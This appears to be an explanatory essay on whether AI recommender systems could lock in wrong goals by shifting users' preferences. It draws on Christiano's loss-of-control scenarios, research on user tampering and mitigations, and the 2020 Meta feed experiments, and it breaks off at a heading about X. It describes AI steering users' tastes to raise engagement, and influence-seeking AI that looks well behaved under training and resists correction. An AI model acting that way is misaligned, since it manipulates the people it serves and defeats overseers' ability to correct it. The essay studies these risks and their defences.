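# Can AI systems lock in the wrong goals by changing what people want?

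## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the next video or the posts at the top of a feed. Its developers cannot directly measure whether people got what they came for, so they score the system on something their servers can record. For a video feed, that is often watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Watch time is one measure of engagement, which means observable use of a product, such as clicks, replies and return visits.

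Suppose a woman opens such a feed to learn how to repair furniture. At first it shows her tutorials. Short clips of other people restoring old chairs keep her watching longer, so the system shows her more of them. For a while this annoys her, because she isn't learning anything. If the annoyance lasts, she complains or leaves, and the company has a reason to change something. But perhaps she comes to like the clips. A year later she opens the feed to watch them, and she would tell a company survey that she was satisfied. Minutes watched still don't measure whether she is learning what she came to learn, but she no longer gives the company a reason to fix that.

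The worry is that something like this could happen to a whole society if AI systems ran much more than video feeds, and that it could be permanent.

Watch time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people care about. Proxies often work tolerably well at first, since people do tend to watch useful videos for longer than useless ones. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, holds that such a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

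One of the four mechanisms they list is causal, meaning that the optimizer's own actions change the relationship that made the proxy useful. Their example is a model of wind speeds used to decide where to build windmills, since enough windmills in one place alter the wind. A feed that changes its viewers resembles this. But Goodhart's law usually describes a proxy that stops tracking a fixed goal, whereas with a feed the goal can also move towards the proxy, and the two may then look well matched again.

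For example, suppose the woman originally wanted 80% tutorials and 20% clips, and the feed now serves 30% tutorials. Proxy drift, the growing gap between what optimized systems deliver and what people wanted from them, has reached 50 percentage points in her case. But she now wants only 35% tutorials, so she feels a gap of just 5 points. People complain about the gap they feel.

People's tastes change even without a feed, so the feed may not have caused all of her change. The induced preference shift is the difference between the preferences she has after using the system and those she would have had without it. If she would have drifted to 70% tutorials without the feed, the induced shift is 35 points. A study that only compared her preferences before and after would find a change of 45 points and overstate the feed's effect by ten.

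The general name for this is endogenous preference change, in which the system or market that serves people's wants also changes them. A lot of recommender software does not account for it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that matrix factorization, a well-known method that works from a table of users' preferences over items, treats the table as constant, even though the method's recommendations may be changing users' tastes.

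Lock-in is a state that persists indefinitely because whatever would have reversed it is gone or too weak. A bad feed that runs for ten years until somebody replaces it does not meet this strict definition.

### Preferences, beliefs, habits and behaviour

Researchers who study these systems often measure one thing and others cite them for another, so it matters what a preference is. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) class preferences as conative states, which concern what the world ought to be like. Beliefs are cognitive states, which concern what the world is like. The woman who prefers clips to tutorials may also believe, wrongly, that the clips are teaching her joinery. She can test that belief by trying to cut a joint, but no comparable test would show that her preference is mistaken.

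The distinction affects what evidence can support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) concerns a loop in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn people's views, feed them back to users, and then learn from the result. The paper discusses values as well as beliefs, but its central hypothesis is that the loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. Evidence could fully confirm that hypothesis without showing whether the population had come to want different things.

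It is less clear whether habits count as preferences. Franklin and colleagues include them, under a definition broad enough to cover automatic and unconscious liking. A narrower definition that excludes habits works better for an argument about whether people will object. A man who opens an app forty times a day without deciding to, and wishes he didn't, has a habit that conflicts with his preferences, and he may complain about the app more bitterly than anyone.

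A platform's logs record users' behaviour. Economists often infer from this kind of evidence that someone who picks one option over another prefers it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives one reason to be cautious about this inference: behaviour depends on the options a user has at the time. A viewer who finds nine clips and one tutorial on her screen will probably watch mostly clips, whatever she likes best.

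Franklin and colleagues also cite a more formal obstacle, Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behavior without making normative assumptions. If a woman watches clips for three hours in an evening, she may love clips and be spending her time as she means to, but her behavior fits equally well with her wanting to sand a chair instead and being unable to stop watching.

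Asking people directly avoids some of this, though they may misreport what they want and the wording of a question can sway them. Behaviour and preferences also influence each other. Franklin and colleagues stress that people often do a thing first and come to like it afterwards. A change in what people watch might therefore start to change what they want, or it might only reflect a change in what they are offered.

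### Christiano's two stories

Much of the large-scale version of the worry comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by Paul Christiano on the forum LessWrong. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people intend. The post has two parts and describes what he thinks would happen if that problem went unsolved.

Part I starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. If Christiano wants Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows which attempts succeeded. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and improving reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life. In each pair, the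 measurable goal is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for ones that raise the measured score.

People will try to use this power by building proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies will diverge from the goals. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement tries to reduce complaints and make citizens feel secure, and eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while people notice such problems and fix the proxies. As the system grows more complex, people can no longer work out the fixes by reasoning, so the fixing also has to proceed by trial and error, with a measurable objective of its own. Human intentions become one of many forces shaping where society goes. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He doubts there would be a definite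 moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

Tobias Baumann, commenting under the post, asked why AI should make this worse, given that humans and their organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure. He thought a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that this was not a necessary feature of AI, but thought it was what was most likely to go wrong. Another commenter, Zvi, had nearly the opposite complaint, that the story sounded like a description of current events.

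Part II concerns influence-seeking AI, which acts to gain or keep power over its surroundings, including over attempts to change it. Training keeps systems that perform well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well because that is a way to gain influence. Developers therefore could not detect it from its score. If they favoured systems that seemed well behaved, they might only be selecting for the appearance of good behaviour. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In his story, they stay useful until a period of strain, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover control.

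### Why people could not simply put it right

A society that discovers its crime figures are worthless can start measuring crime differently. Unless something prevents that, the bad period described in Part I will end. Carl Shulman made this point in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to make better-aligned AI and to "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they have lost the power to reverse such things, the situation will progress to a near-total loss of control. He thought anything in between was unstable.

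In Part I of "What failure looks like", AI systems do not directly cause human extinction, so the scenario counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right only if humanity gets stuck in some worse world. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) proposed five mechanisms that might keep humanity stuck, ranging from short-term competitive incentives to opposition from the AI systems themselves.

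The original post covers this step in about a sentence, arguing that large-scale attempts at repair would run into the combined optimization of millions of systems pursuing simple goals. Christiano gave a fuller answer in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research. He argued that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done, and "that system could clearly stop you". This answer relies on AI systems having the power to resist, which makes Part I rather similar to Part II.

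Preference change would supply a different reason, one that doesn't require the machines to resist. People would still be able to put things right but would no longer want to. To correct a system, people have to notice that it serves them badly, object, and get it changed. The woman with the chair notices that her feed has changed but no longer minds, so she doesn't object. In Christiano's police example, the process fails earlier, at noticing, because citizens with a false sense of security still want to be safe but are mistaken about whether they are.

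Assistants that tell users what they want to hear could cause a similar break. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), this sycophancy may distort how well the assistant appears to match the user, suppressing the signal that would have led the user to correct it. The same paper reports a lock-in that works in the opposite direction from the woman's case. In its model, an assistant that closely fits a user earns trust, the user relies on it more, and its influence then holds the user to the old preferences it had learnt. AI systems could cause lock-in either by freezing what people want or by changing it, but evidence of freezing does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

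### The five claims

For AI systems to lock in the wrong goals by changing what people want, five things have to be true.

1. **Optimizing a proxy creates pressure to change users.** A system can raise its score by altering what people want, and the way developers train it pushes it in that direction, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims of social media feeds.
2. **The changes are real, sizeable and lasting.** People who use the system come to want different things from what they would otherwise have wanted, by enough to matter, and they do not drift back soon after they stop.
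3. **The changes spread through a society.** They add up across many users, or pass from users to everyone else.
4. **They remove the objections that would prompt correction.** People with the new preferences no longer complain about the gap between the proxy and the original aim.
5. **Nothing else restores those objections.** No outsider, rival product or later generation brings the complaint back with enough force to get the system changed.

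Each of these can fail on its own. Feeds might shift people's tastes without any pressure to do so, simply because people grow fond of what they see often, and then we would have no particular reason to expect the shifts to favour the proxy. The pressure might be strong but its effects tiny, or gone a month after someone deletes the app. Large changes in individuals could go in different directions and leave what a society wants overall about the same. A whole population could acquire new tastes and still complain, just as a smoker can enjoy cigarettes and still want to quit. And even if every user stopped complaining, people who had never used the system might still object.

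The argument needs all five claims, so moderate doubts about each one add up. As a hypothetical example, if each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Even if the last claim is false, there is still reason to worry, because people could be badly served for many years without complaining before anyone fixed the problem.

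All five claims could be true without settling whether any of this would be bad. The feed serves the woman well judged by what she wants now, but not by what she wanted a year ago. Hers may be an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting her wants to what is on offer. But people acquire tastes they are glad of in much the same way, from whatever is playing in the house. Calling the locked-in goals wrong therefore requires some view about which of a person's preferences count. Clarke left the question open even at the largest scale. His list of worlds that might get locked in runs from one in which humans slowly die out to one in which they lead fairly worthwhile lives, helped by AI systems whose proxies ended up capturing much of what people value.

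## How optimizing engagement creates pressure to change users

A feed might raise engagement just by giving people more of what they want, which would be little cause for worry. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well engagement matched what users wanted on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all of these tweets in a mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

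Users rated the algorithm's tweets higher than the chronological ones overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. Its political tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and users rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological feed. So the company could not infer from the extra time that users were seeing more of what they said they wanted, and for political tweets that inference would have been the opposite of what users reported.

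The gap is modest, and the audit covered a single period. It didn't test whether anyone's wants had changed, and Milli and colleagues mention that other researchers have failed to find lasting effects of ranking on beliefs.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the gap can arise even when a platform's owners only want to make users happy, rather than profit from their time. The user in its model has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, whose preferences the paper treats as the user's real ones. An item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a 1 − *q* chance that system 2 will get nothing from any further item, and every item takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere.

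Suppose, as a made-up example, that system 2 wants five items on average (*q* = 0.8), each item is worth 1.5 to it, and the time each one takes is worth 1. Without system 1, a session averages five items and the user gains 2.5. If *p* is one half, she watches one extra item on average after she has had enough, so the session lengthens to six items and her gain falls to 1.5. If *p* is three quarters, she watches three extra items on average, so the session lengthens to eight and she ends up 0.5 worse off than if she had never opened the app. A platform that recorded only session length would count both changes as improvements.

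At that point, users thinking with system 2 foresee the loss and stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly quit. They don't think all engaging content works this way. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl, which is kind if the bowl held salad but may not be if it held potato chips.

Preferences are fixed in this model. The user leaves because she still wants five items, and her leaving is a form of correction. If the platform could get her to want eight, she would stay.

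### Russell's claim and a simpler explanation

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that feeds already change people's preferences, rather than just showing them what they like to click on. For an algorithm that maximizes clicks, he writes, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." A feed can more reliably find items that a predictable user will click on, and he thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable.

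Predictability can't be all that matters, because a user who ignores everything is predictable but earns the company nothing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader account, in which some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may be available for them, or they may be stronger and so produce more engagement.

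The forum user zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that Russell's mechanism could work in principle but doubted that it was at work yet. zdgroff argued that modifying people is hard, and expected any gain from it to be swamped by noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they already liked. A commenter, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that click-maximizing algorithms show people extreme political content because people click on it. This may well make people more extreme, but as a by-product of maximizing clicks.

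Another commenter, SamClarke, questioned what it would mean for a current model to radicalize people "intentionally". If changing users is a good way to score well, training can select a model that does it, however we describe the model's goals. In reply, reallyeli dropped the word "intentionally" and asked whether training would still have selected a model that showed people extreme content if that content did not make them more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

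### When changing the user pays

Training would select something different in a hypothetical feed that shows one user one kind of content per session. Content B produces 0.6 units of engagement every time. Content A produces only 0.2 at first, but the user grows to like it, and each showing produces 0.1 more than the last, up to 1.0.

Myopic optimization means choosing each item for its immediate reward. A myopic system shows B in every session because B earns 0.6 right away and A earns only 0.2. Long-horizon optimization means choosing a sequence of items for its total reward, including rewards that come from changing the user. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward. Over 20 sessions, B earns 12. A earns 5.4 over the first nine sessions, the same as B, and 1.0 in each of the other eleven, for a total of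 16.4. A long-horizon system therefore shows A.

If the user's taste had not changed, 20 sessions of A would have earned only 4, and neither system would have chosen it. The only reason to show A is that it changes her taste, so this is steering by reallyeli's test. By her original taste, those 20 sessions are worth 4 to her, but by the end she prefers A to B and has no complaint.

The result depends on how much later rewards count, and developers often make them count for less than earlier ones. If each session counts for 90% as much as the one before, A still has the higher total over 20 sessions, but at 80% B does. The user might also leave during the four sessions in which A is worse than B would have been. And the system has to learn in training that A improves, which it won't if it tries A twice, gets 0.2 and 0.3, and stops. The arithmetic would be the same if A were something good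 for her, such as opera.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formalizes the test. It defines "user tampering" as a recommender system manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy that maximizes long-term engagement. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences.

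To find out whether a system can learn to tamper with users' preferences, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path that runs from a recommendation, through the user's preferences, to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contains a related theorem, that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. The absence of a path through preferences would rule out steering, but almost every feed has such a path, because what people see affects what they like, which affects what they click on. Finding the path therefore shows only that steering is possible.

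The definition of exploiting is also fairly broad. Suppose a myopic feed has shown A five times by accident. It now picks A because the next showing will earn 0.7, whereas it would have picked B if tastes were fixed. It therefore counts as exploiting user tampering, though it has only followed a taste it created by accident.

### Whether training finds the incentive

A system might have an incentive and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. The system may still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive, perhaps because training was too short.

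Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news feed could cause such a shift by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether making a system myopic keeps such incentives hidden. In their simple game, a system either cooperates or defects each round. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A system that counts only the current round should always defect, and systems trained in the ordinary way with future rewards weighted at zero nearly always did.

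They then added an outer loop, which trained many systems side by side and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behavior. None of the systems counted future rewards, but those that had cooperated in earlier rounds were now collecting points for it, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, learned to cooperate in three of five runs without any outer loop. This happened because each action was correlated with the previous one, and the method credited the present action with reward that the previous one had earned.

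This matters for real feeds because companies have outer loops too. Platforms test versions of their ranking algorithm against each other, as Milli and colleagues note, and look for the ones that retain users best. If the tests run for long enough, companies could end up choosing a version that changes its users, even if the engineers built every version only to predict the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which readers always become more interested in the topic of the top article and return more often if they like what they find. Adding the outer loop made the feed's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, systems with the outer loop had slightly less drift than those with ordinary training. The researchers stress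 that they built the drift into the simulation, so they found that an outer loop can increase it. They add that the same problem can arise wherever developers train on human feedback, which would include chatbots trained on users' approval.

The feed in that simulation doesn't have to sacrifice clicks for users to drift, but the system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation must first accept a lower chance of clicks, as with content A. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side make her more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%.

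They trained a Q-learning system on five such users. With left-wing users, it began by recommending centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed the users' political leaning. For most of the second quarter it recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It spent the second half recommending left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom recommendations could not shift in this simulation, mostly got centrist articles.

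A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, performed about as well. This suggests that a company could stop steering users without losing much engagement, at least under conditions like those simulated, although the random phase would still polarize some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a more worrying conclusion, that training kept producing the steering policy even though a safer one was about as good. They acknowledge that their model of polarization is greatly simplified. It shows that a standard algorithm can find a way to increase engagement by polarizing users if one exists, but not whether one exists for real users.

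### Predicting the shift and penalizing it

Carroll and colleagues want companies to estimate how a feed would change its users before launching it. Their method represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, the vector $u_t$, and each item as a vector $x_t$ of the same length. The item's value to the user is $u_t^T x_t$, which you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the entries stand for tutorials and clips, a user with preferences (0.8, 0.2) gets a value of 0.8 from a pure tutorial and 0.2 from a pure clip.

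Companies see clicks rather than the preference vector, so the method needs a choice model, an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Here the chance that a user picks an item from the selection on offer is proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^T x}$, with an adjustment for how common that item is in the selection. The user tends to pick what she values most, and does so more consistently when β is larger. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behavioural data can replace this kind of assumption. However, the estimates remained fairly accurate when Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a somewhat wrong choice model.

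Next, a neural network learns from logs of what earlier feeds offered and what users chose. It guesses the user's next preferences, and training adjusts it until these guesses, combined with the choice model, predict the choices in the logs. To test a new feed, the researchers let it make recommendations to the network's simulated users, add their simulated choices to the history, and repeat.

None of this establishes whether the predicted shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define bad shifts by naming two "safe shifts" that they more or less trust and flagging feeds whose effects are very different. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural" change, which they approximate by how the user's preferences would move if a feed recommended items at random. This is a strange approximation, since few people would watch randomly chosen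 videos without a feed, but it does remove the effect of the feed's choices about what to show.

They measure the distance from a safe shift as how much less the user would have valued the items she actually chose under the safe preferences. In the illustration above, 20 sessions of A are worth 16.4 by her changing taste and 4 by her original taste, so the distance is 12.4, compared with zero for B.

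The penalty adds the two safe valuations to the training objective with the same weight as engagement. If her tastes would naturally have stayed the same, A scores 16.4 + 4 + 4 = 24.4 and B scores 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, so even a long-horizon system shows B.

Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Near certain directions the users chose less randomly, which made it profitable to move them there. These are the average totals for three feeds, with the users' items valued in each of the three ways:

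| Feed | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon feed got the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. Measured by the sum, it did 35% worse than the myopic feed, which did 40% worse than the penalized feed.

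The penalized feed was trained to maximize the sum, so its win on that measure is less impressive than it looks. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% relative to the long-horizon feed. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company whose income depends on engagement might disagree.

These results relied on exact knowledge of how the simulated users changed. When the learned network replaced that knowledge, the metric still ranked penalized feeds above unpenalized ones, but it greatly overestimated the worst feed, an unpenalized long-horizon one, scoring it 7.17 when its true score was 3.36.

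All of the users were simulated, and the researchers chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so these percentages are not estimates for real feeds. The researchers write that how much manipulative influence occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

### What deployed feeds optimize

How much of this applies to real feeds depends partly on whether companies train them over long horizons. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, such as replying to it or spending at least two minutes on it. They also cite reporting from December 2021 that TikTok's algorithm used predictions of each user's viewing time, likes and comments. A system that ranks items by the predicted response to each one is close to the myopic case.

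But large platforms have also used reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that YouTube and Meta were among those leading this work, and that it had significantly improved real-world performance. A commenter on zdgroff's post pointed to a Facebook paper about using reinforcement learning to adjust notifications, but couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have done just as well.

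Whether a system has an incentive to change users depends on how far ahead it looks, not only on whether it uses reinforcement learning. In the illustration, a system that looked ahead eight sessions would still show B. These descriptions are also several years old, so they are weak evidence about the feeds of 2026. The models and simulations do support the claim that if training rewards results over a long enough period, and if people's tastes respond to what they see in a way that increases that reward, there is pressure to change those tastes, and standard methods can find ways to do so.

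### Shifts without any incentive

Myopic feeds can also change their users. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, each time a feed correctly picks out a reader's favourite topic, it deepens that taste. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the myopic feed moved users towards the same region as the long-horizon feed, but less strongly. This drift still tends to favour the proxy, because the feed mostly shows people things that already earn engagement. It is more limited than steering, though, because a myopic feed would not show someone A through four poor sessions for the sake of later ones.

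*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive to steer users. It treats a user's preferences as a "delicate" part of the system's environment, because it is hard to specify which preferences a system should reward and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. A path-specific objective counts a recommendation's effects on reward, except those that come from changing the user's preferences. To calculate it, developers replace the user's predicted preferences with the ones she would have had under some default, such as her present preferences held fixed. Content A then scores 0.2 in every session, for a total of 4 compared with B's 12, and B scores higher however many sessions the system plans for.

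In one of their examples, an agent is heading for a melting ice cream. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the long path gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent learns to shove the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, but will use the short one if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, a feed with this objective would serve clips to someone who had come to like them for other reasons, but would have no incentive to make her like them.

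Choosing the right default is difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a feed with an outdated model of a user would keep showing her too little about politics after she had become interested in it on her own. A better default would follow how her preferences would change without the feed's influence. But experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, so developers would again rely on a model of how people change.

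Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Readers' interests still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even purely random recommendations caused some change. Krueger and colleagues had suggested rotating systems between separate groups of users so that no system would benefit from its own earlier influence. In this simulation, rotation slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would apply to this kind of drift whether or not the feed had an incentive to cause it, but it would also apply to changes the user was glad of.

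Removing the incentive therefore makes a feed safe only if people's preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and face influences that pull in many directions. A simulation in which readers always grow fonder of what they see can't test this hypothesis about real people.

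## What experiments on feeds show about political views

Simulated users change however their programmers choose, so researchers have to alter real feeds to find out whether feeds change real people. Several large experiments have done this to study political views.

The surveys in these experiments cover both political preferences, such as wanting the government to deal with immigration before healthcare, and political beliefs, such as thinking that prosecutors broke the law when they investigated a politician. Many also cover affective polarization, which is feeling warm towards your own party and cold towards the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

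### Switching a feed off and switching it on

If heavy Facebook users have more extreme views than light users, Facebook may not be the reason. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who already have extreme views are more likely to seek out content they agree with.

Researchers deal with this problem by assigning feeds to participants at random. The groups then resemble each other on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so each group's views indicate what the other's would have been with a different feed. If their views later differ by more than chance would explain, the feeds caused the difference.

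Random assignment can't detect influence that reaches both groups. Suppose a feed makes a woman's brother angrier about politics, and he argues with her every Sunday. Her views may change whichever feed she is assigned, so comparing the groups will miss the effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials suit simpler individual outcomes but are a poor way to study society-wide outcomes such as polarization.

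Results can also depend on whether researchers switch the algorithm on or off. Suppose an algorithm permanently moves new users' views by 10 points in their first month, then has no further effect. Switching it on for people who have never had it will show a 10-point effect. If researchers instead switch it off for long-standing users, they will find no effect, which could be misread as evidence that the algorithm is harmless. The two tests agree only if the effect wears off as quickly as it builds up. This is a problem for anyone worried about lock-in, because switching a feed off can't reveal the lasting effects that matter most to their argument.

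### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on three experiments that removed something from users' feeds for three months. Meta paid the research costs but could not block the results, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

The first experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved randomly chosen users from the normal algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first. Figures in the team's press release, which appears in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, imply that these users spent about a fifth less time on the platform than users who kept the algorithm. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy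 sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, political content rose from 13.5% to about 15.6%, and uncivil content fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%.

Their views did not change significantly. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, on polarization over issues, or on political knowledge.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the political news in their feeds by more than half, and participants knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. So the surveys could detect at least one effect of altering a feed, though it was on people's knowledge.

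Nyhan and colleagues ran the third experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. They moved posts, political or not, lower in a participant's feed if the posts came from friends, pages or groups that shared the participant's political leaning. This cut the share of what participants saw from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. In a typical day, a participant saw 92 such posts out of 255, compared with 143 out of 267 in the control group. The share from sources on the other side of politics rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and politically mixed sources accounted for the rest of the change.

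None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The researchers also found no sign that effects differed by age or by how many years someone had been on Facebook.

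Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023). Whether that is right depends on what counts as modest. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 a year and 0.006 every three months. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues expected to be able to detect was 0.019, three times the three-month figure. If feeds had caused all of the growth at a steady rate, removing them completely for three months might still have produced no detectable result, and these experiments removed only part of a feed.

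Long-term trends are a better reason than the Meta experiments to doubt that feeds have been the main cause of the growth in affective polarization. It was rising in the United States long before social media existed, and it has not consistently risen in other countries with the same platforms. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the Americans who were least likely to use the internet.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said in the press release that they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. The experiments might have been too short, the platforms might already have had their effect, or people might get most of their information elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues also warned that adding like-minded content might increase polarization more than removing it would reduce it. They had chosen to remove such content rather than add it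 for ethical reasons.

### Meta's emergency measures

An experiment on a feed also depends on the company keeping the feed the same. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though they gave the control group an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the study.

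Bagchi and colleagues looked at a separate Meta dataset of how often Facebook users saw links to news articles. After election day, the share of those views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of that gap.

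If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta has not published the timing of most of the changes. A surge in election misinformation could also have hidden some of the effect of Meta's measures.

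*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed Thorp and Vinson's editorial *Context matters in social media* (2024) alongside the criticism. The editors accepted that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The original authors published a reply, Courthouse News reported. They had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with a different ranking system, but had not told readers that the ranking system changed during the study.

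The dispute is mostly about what people saw, but it also affects the findings on attitudes. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, the changes were also meant to slow the spread of viral content and increase the moderation of inflammatory posts. The feed that the researchers switched off may therefore have been unusually mild, which would make it less surprising that nobody's views changed. The like-minded sources experiment ran on Facebook on the same dates, so the same doubt probably applies to it.

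### Switching the algorithm on at X

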